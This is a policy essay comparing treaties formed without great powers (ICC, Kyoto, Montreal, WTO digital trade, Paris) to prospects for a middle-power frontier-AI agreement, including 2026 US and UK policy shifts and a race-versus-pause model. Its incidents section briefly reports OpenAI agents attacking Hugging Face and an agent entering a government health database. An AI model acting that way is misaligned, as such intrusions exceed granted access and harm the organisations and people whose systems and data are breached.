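The International Criminal Court had about 125 members in 2025, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. It can try citizens of those countries for crimes committed on a member's territory, and it has issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin of Russia and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have had a duty to arrest him. But Mongolia did not arrest Putin when he visited in 2024, and Hungary did not arrest Netanyahu when he visited in 2025, although both countries were members.

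By the end of 2025, everyone the International Criminal Court had convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity came from an African country. The United States has sanctioned the court's officials, but in 2011 it voted for the Security Council to refer Libya to the court. The court has therefore helped powers that have not joined more than it has endangered them, although it has made travel harder for some of their allies and leaders.

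### The Kyoto and Montreal protocols

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty, it needed almost every other large emitter. Japan, Canada and Russia used this leverage to get more generous credit for their forests. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization. The American exit gave the next most reluctant countries more bargaining power, as Underdal's law predicts.

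In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, 35 countries had targets to cut emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels, according to the economist Bård Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Canada withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets, though some had to buy credits, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry accounted for much of the reduction. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets. Japan and Russia accepted no targets for the second period, and the amendment that set up that period came into force on the period's last day, 31 December 2020.

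Compliance was therefore high but the global result was poor, as Barrett's theory predicts for a treaty that does nothing to deter free-riding. Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members could not trade those chemicals with non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A company could no longer escape the rules by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting from there.

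The Montreal Protocol has phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals it bans, but no superpower stayed out of it. Every UN member has joined, and the United States was one of its main supporters. Barrett thinks the benefits were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The reverse is true in the modified example, where the large country's cost is 19.25 and its own benefit is only 5.5.

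Trade measures and money then helped to bring in countries with less to gain. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed to create a fund for poorer countries' conversion costs. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, so members could refuse to trade with outsiders without giving up refrigeration.

### The 2026 agreement on digital trade

A recent precedent comes from the WTO's conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. On 28 March 2026, 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade agreed how to bring a set of digital trade rules into force among themselves, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan, in *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with Interim Arrangements* (2026). The rules cover electronic signatures, paperless customs procedures and personal data, and bar customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads.

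Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook would have required the support of every member. The participants instead planned a separate binding treaty that will expire once the WTO adopts the rules, as Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis* explained before the conference. CGTN (2026) reported that once 45 members accept the treaty, it will take effect for those that have accepted it. In June the participants were aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

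The United States had declined to endorse the digital trade rules in 2024. At Yaoundé, the United States and Brazil could not agree to extend a separate ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which had applied to all WTO members for more than 25 years. That ban lapsed, according to Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. The 66 members adopting the rules would still ban these duties among themselves.

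In *How to rebuild what the great powers broke*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the political scientist Yves Tiberghien treats the WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce as a success for middle powers. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the work, but China, one of the two superpowers, also took part. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists it among the sponsors, along with the EU, Canada, South Korea and even Argentina.

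The agreement also avoids Barrett's problem, because members receive most of the benefit from one another. If Singapore accepts a Canadian company's electronic signature, both countries gain, whatever the United States does. A country outside the agreement has no right to the same treatment. But nobody can measure the agreement's effect on trade until it is in force.

Coalitions have had other successes without the United States. Patrick cites a group led by France and Costa Rica that formed in 2021 to protect 30 percent of the Earth's land and sea. Less than two years later, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, which the United States has never ratified, adopted the same goal. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic treaty without the United States in May 2025, but left the difficult question of how to share dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines made from them, to a later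 annex.

### Simulations of an American exit from the Paris Agreement

Nobody can observe how a treaty would have fared if an absent country had stayed. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate this in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, using a computer model of 162 actors, counting the EU as one. Every five years, each actor sets a new target for cutting emissions, based on what it would do anyway and what it believes others have promised and delivered.

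A "reciprocity" setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly actors respond to one another. At 0.5, a country raises its own effort by half a point when it thinks the others have raised theirs by one. These responses can build on one another. If all countries were identical and trusted one another completely, a one-point fall in what each would do regardless of the others would lower every target by 2 points at 0.5 and by 10 points at 0.9.

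The researchers examined just over a million combinations of settings, divided among three cases: the United States stays, delays its cuts by four years, or delays them by ten. The figures below are for runs in which no country weakened an earlier target.

| Case | Runs that stayed within the emissions budget for 2°C | Lowest reciprocity setting in a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| The United States stays | 0.64 percent | 0.2 |
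| Four-year delay | 0.33 percent | 0.3 |
| Ten-year delay | 0.12 percent | 0.5 |

In these climate simulations, an American exit did most harm in the conditions where cooperation would otherwise have worked best. With no reciprocity between countries, an American delay made little difference to the others. With very high reciprocity, a ten-year American delay postponed global zero emissions by about ten years. In one fairly optimistic run, the exit at first mainly affected American emissions, but after about 2040 it did more damage by weakening other countries' efforts.

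The percentages are not probabilities. Sælen told Carbon Brief in *Four more years of Donald Trump could 'delay global emissions cuts'* that the model's scenarios were not all equally likely. The researchers had no data for setting the level of reciprocity. They left out the possibility that countries do more when others do less, as well as the American states and companies that kept their own climate commitments. The United States returned to the agreement in 2021 and left again under President Trump's second administration, a sequence that none of the three cases covers.

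Other researchers expect less damage. *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* argues that an American exit does not undermine other countries' pledges, because domestic politics now drives climate policy. Sælen and colleagues note that Luke Kemp has suggested a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the agreement than inside it. The November 2025 climate conference in Brazil reached 29 agreements by consensus without the United States, according to Patrick, so the process at least survived. This does not show whether other countries would have cut their emissions more with American participation.

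An earlier model by some of the same researchers, in Saelen, Sprinz and colleagues' *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (2018), covered climate clubs, which are smaller groups of willing countries. In the model, the clubs suffered considerably from the lack of American leadership. Whether the United States was a potential follower or a laggard mattered less.

### Whether voters want to act when others do not

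A democratic government will find it easier to stay in an agreement if its voters don't mind that another country is absent. Tingley and Tomz (2013) examined this in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, using surveys from 26 countries. In the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 percent said that their side should do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less. In a second survey, covering 16 richer and poorer countries, 86 percent favoured acting whether or not other governments reached an agreement.

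They then asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in five situations, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and more than 70 when they made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries burned more. A little over half the respondents gave the same answer every time, and 23 percent consistently followed other countries' example.

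On this evidence, a holdout mainly deprives an agreement of the extra support its participation would have brought, and does not reduce existing support. The American sample came from an online work platform and contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though the pattern was similar in both parties. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found much the same in China and the United States, where other countries' emissions cuts raised support for action at home but their increases did not necessarily lower it.

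Tingley and Tomz also found considerable support for imposing economic sanctions on polluters and shaming them in international meetings, especially when the polluters were violating a treaty. Voters might be less willing to punish a country that never joined a treaty, because it has broken no promise.

Experiments on an actual withdrawal had similar results, according to Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). After President Trump announced the second American exit from the Paris Agreement, support for it among Republicans was 9.3 points lower than before. In Argentina, news of the exit slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement. A leader's decision to leave appears to persuade mainly that leader's own supporters.

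The closest experiments on AI address somewhat different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first had the largest effect. People chose those proposals 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, about four times the gap between international and national rules.

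Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Indians favoured international rules even though their government has been doubtful about binding ones. But the proposals didn't specify which countries would take part, so respondents who chose international rules may have assumed that the United States and China would be bound by them.

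Public reaction to military AI may be the opposite of the reaction to climate change. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal AI weapons became more supportive of such weapons. But concern about rivals does not always outweigh concern about safety. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

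None of these AI studies tests the situation a middle-power coalition would face, in which a major power refuses to join. Researchers could test it by asking Canadians or Koreans about the same agreement on AI testing, telling some that the United States had joined and others that it had refused.

### How far the record applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI shares some features with each of these cases, but the likeness is never complete.

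| Feature of frontier AI | Closest case | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| One or two countries cause most of the risk | Kyoto Protocol | AI is more concentrated: the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers |
| Governments think they need it for defence | Nuclear weapons ban | AI also has civilian uses that every country wants |
| Some precautions are cheap compared with the harm | Montreal Protocol | Members did not depend on the holdouts' products |
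| Members gain from compatible rules among themselves | E-commerce agreement | Members had most of world trade, while a middle-power coalition would have little frontier development |
| A foreigner can cause harm on a member's territory | International Criminal Court | Developers have customers and sometimes assets within reach of members' courts |
| Companies can take part without their government | Paris Agreement | There are few frontier developers, so each signature covers more of the risk |

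Stigma worked against landmines because armies could do without them, at least in peacetime. It might also work against uses of AI that few governments want to defend, such as helping a private group make a biological weapon. It is unlikely to make a superpower give up its best general-purpose models, which it values for its economy as well as its armed forces.

Trade measures are more promising for enforcing testing requirements than for enforcing limits on capability. Members of the Montreal Protocol had substitutes for the chemicals they banned. The obvious substitute for an untested model is the same model after testing, and testing costs a developer a small fraction of what training does. A coalition that demanded a less capable model would ask its own companies to accept a worse product while competitors elsewhere kept the better one. Middle powers could also restrict chip supplies,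 but they would have a realistic chance of success only if they acted together.

Some dangers from frontier AI differ from all of these cases. When a country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions, it does some good whatever other countries emit. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, careful behaviour by nine countries might achieve little if a tenth was careless.

Barrett's example gives a very different result in that situation. Suppose that every country receives 10 if all ten contribute and nothing if even one refuses. No country then wants to leave a complete agreement, because it would lose its net gain of 6.5. But if one country refuses, the other nine each contribute 3.5 and receive nothing. Against this kind of danger, a coalition without the main developers' governments would be useful chiefly as a way to bring them in.

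Advanced AI is also easier to copy and hide than a coal plant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If so, even an agreement that included both superpowers would have to cover many more people and places over time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of two countries that agree to hold back. As computing power grows, a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less time to gain a decisive lead, so its rival must monitor it more closely. This monitoring can become too burdensome for the agreement to last. A slow negotiation could therefore use up much of the time in which such an agreement would hold. The landmine ban took little more than two years from Canada's proposal to entry into force, while the digital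 trade rules will have taken about eight years if they take effect in 2027.

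## What changes a sceptical government's position

Middle powers drafting rules for frontier AI have to decide whether to proceed without a sceptical government or write a text that it could join in a few years. Concessions to that government are wasted if its scepticism is fixed, but leaving room for it may be the better choice if its position can change. President Trump's tone on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 and now plans to put AI at the top of its G20 agenda.

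### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. A government bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, companies and voters at home whose support it needs to carry out a deal. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the deals that would win enough support in a government's own country. Governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

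In the invented negotiation over testing rules, the least willing state rejected anything stricter than 2 out of 10. Putnam's theory suggests how that limit, which Underdal's law takes as given, could rise. Suppose the state's software companies oppose anything above 2, but its banks would accept 5. If AI agents attack the banks and the governing party starts to listen to the banks, the limit may rise even if foreign governments offer nothing new. An election can also raise the limit by changing whose support the government needs.

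The procedure for approving a deal also matters. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. But a president can agree to exchange incident reports without asking the Senate. Putnam also noted that a leader can refuse a deal that people at home would accept. So support among American voters is not enough while the president is opposed.

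Foreign pressure sometimes helps one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy and used the summit to get it adopted. Pressure can also discredit the people it is meant to help. Leicht says this has happened to American safety advocates.

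### When pausing serves a government's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how worried a government must be before it limits its own AI through a moratorium on superintelligence, a threshold that Putnam's theory does not specify. In their model, two superpowers each choose once between racing and pausing, which means stopping temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible.

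A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a harm of C. The winner loses control 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses also improves a state's chance of winning.

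Pausing is a state's best choice once C reaches a threshold, which depends on what the rival does:

| If the rival | Pause when C is at least |
|---|---|
| pauses | [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1 |
| races | [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1 |

Here s is the chance that a state keeps control if it races and wins (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B measures the advantage gained by racing and equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires.

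In the paper's "informed enemies" case, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. If the two states are equally capable, q is 0.5, and racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives one state's expected payoff at three values of C.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
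|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Each government would pause regardless of what the other did only if it thought losing control was at least about nine times as bad as winning was good. If that ratio were between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Inspections and warning channels would be most useful in that range.

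A lead changes the result. A state with an 88 percent chance of winning when both made the same choice would pause once C passed about 1.4, whatever its rival did. The weaker state would keep racing against a pausing leader until C passed 3.6. In this model, the American lead makes pausing safer for the United States and gives China more reason to race, whereas President Trump treats that lead as a reason to keep racing.

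These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one of the states still builds superintelligence afterwards, so it does not describe a permanent ban. It also leaves out secret cheating. A single number, s, sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, but a sceptic may think the danger small and the gain large. If a government put the danger at 1.5 percent but still expected racing to raise its chance of winning to 82 percent, it would join a mutual pause only once C reached about 25, instead of 1.6.

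Middle powers might influence the model's inputs, although they are not players in it. Credible testing could change a superpower's estimate of the danger. An agreement to share the benefits would reduce the winner's advantage, W. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 would cut the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The group's evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so governments can also come to see the danger as smaller.

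### Trump's words and American policy

The strictest American measures on AI in 2026 came before the president's best-known remarks about it, and the autumn record consists mostly of statements. In June the government suspended Anthropic's two strongest models and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described two months of restrictions with few rules and little transparency.

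| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | Tone or policy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings | Tone |
| 14 September | Called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Tone |
| 22 September | Rejected a "globalist scheme" at the UN | Existing policy, in stronger words |
| 24 September | Wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice | Tone |
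| 25 September | Ended a summit with Xi that set up an AI incident channel | Policy, but narrow |
| 4 October | Announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | A new body, not a new rule |
| 8–9 November | Said "I don't mind guardrails" | Tone |
| 19 November | Rejected robust regulation | Existing policy |

Trump's November remark about guardrails was less of a change than it seemed. He had used the same word in Ireland in September without naming any rule he supported, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). In November he told CBS he did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) added that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards but that it was unclear how far he would go. The interview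 followed the midterm elections of 3 November, and in Putnam's terms he may have begun to need different people's support, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Ten days later Trump warned leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that robust regulation would stifle the AI industry. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that Washington had just moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The government was tightening control over who could use AI hardware while its president argued against regulation. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI* (2026) reported that by 20 November he was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules.

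The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force. The task force could mark a real change in the government's position if it gains the power to stop an AI release or require a test.

The incident channel, the clearest diplomatic change, came while Trump was most dismissive of AI guardrails. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" just before the talks with Xi. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. A middle power that judged American policy by the president's speeches would have missed this shift.

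### Britain's course since 2025

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Britain wanted more on security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain's refusal might even show it was willing to defend the agenda of the first AI summit, which it had hosted. Britain was therefore never a sceptic in the American sense, but its refusal still weakened the statement.

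Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. At the UN in September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could use its G20 presidency to agree global principles and standards. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported that he cited Britain's alliance with the United States and its ties with the EU, China, India and Brazil. But Britain did not sign the September Call, despite the appeals at home described in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). It then signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, and within days agreed a joint statement on AI with Norway, one of the Call's two sponsors.

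On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the G20 should agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest budget had added £500 million for measures including frontier AI testing and cyber defences.

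This changes the government's policy as well as its tone, but not its approach to domestic law. At the Labour Party conference, AI minister Kanishka Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought this overstated the law, since a developer that infringed copyright could be sued but would probably not commit a crime. In December the government still wanted an international agreement before dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

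Britain has kept a position between the September Call and American opposition, but it now gives AI safety a much higher priority. In 2025 it complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity, but its own four guardrails are also general. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

The G20 plan needs American consent, and Britain is also in talks with Washington about their technology partnership. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that these talks have resumed but remain stuck over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to the compact. Chatham House (2026), in *How the UK should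 push for safer AI*, also considers it necessary that both superpowers participate. Burnham seems to be choosing his words with Trump in mind. He told the MPs that he was using "President Trump's phrase", guardrails, so that everyone would be "talking the same language".

### Incidents and warnings from developers

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the incident most likely to have changed policy. It came two months before the September Call, which cites incidents of this kind. It also came before Burnham's G20 proposal, but Britain changed prime minister in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each event influenced the proposal.

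Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had signed the Call by 21 September and revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. Public reaction to the news therefore cannot explain why Australia signed, although ministers may have known about the incident earlier. Australia also had a diplomatic motive. It was campaigning for a seat on the Security Council and presented its work on AI risks as part of its case, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). Finland, the Call's other sponsor, was also a candidate.

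The June restrictions in the United States and the May agreement to open talks with China both came before the July attack. The attack therefore cannot explain why the two governments decided to talk, though it may have influenced what they discussed.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credits the AI Security Institute, other leaders and conversations with developers, including Anthropic, for his November announcement. The day before, he had received a letter from the institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These causes may explain the urgency of the announcement and the new committee, but Burnham had already promised in September to put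 AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

Developers' warnings had less visible effect on their own government. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Trump blamed "negative forces" the next day. Amodei and Altman's request to the Security Council later that month did not change the American position either. Norway and Britain acted after hearing from people at the companies, but they had less to lose because the limits would fall mostly on American firms.

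### Public opinion and other governments

The public supported AI rules long before either government changed its position. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. The next month, Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a ControlAI campaign for binding rules, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, but the government still has not introduced a bill.

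American opinion was similar. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding, but that poll dates from 2023 and was about a different question, whether AI threatened humanity's future.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In both Australia and the United States, whose governments took opposite positions on the Call, about half were mainly concerned. In South Korea, which signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration, only 16 percent were mainly concerned. The question was about daily life, so it measures worry about AI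 better than support for international rules.

Public opinion on AI may matter only once politicians fear losing votes over it. AI became a major issue in the American election year partly because of data centres in small towns. But a voter angry about a data centre may want the project stopped and have no view on a treaty.

Other governments have had little visible influence on Washington. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. This measures attention rather than agreement, since it counts speeches for and against global rules alike. The United States accepted the incident channel in the same week, but with China, the only government with a comparable AI industry.

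Britain was more responsive to other governments. It declined to join the Call that Norway and Finland had written, but it signed the Paris text and agreed to work with Norway. It may have been easier to persuade when it could help shape the result.

On this record, a coalition that hopes the United States will join later would do better with a text whose parts governments can accept separately. Washington has already agreed with China to share some information about incidents, and an annex on incident reports would involve a similar commitment. The coalition could keep its testing rules in another part, without weakening them in advance for a government that may never sign. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a text that opened in 2027 might have to be useful to its members without the United States for one to two years, or longer if the next president is also sceptical.
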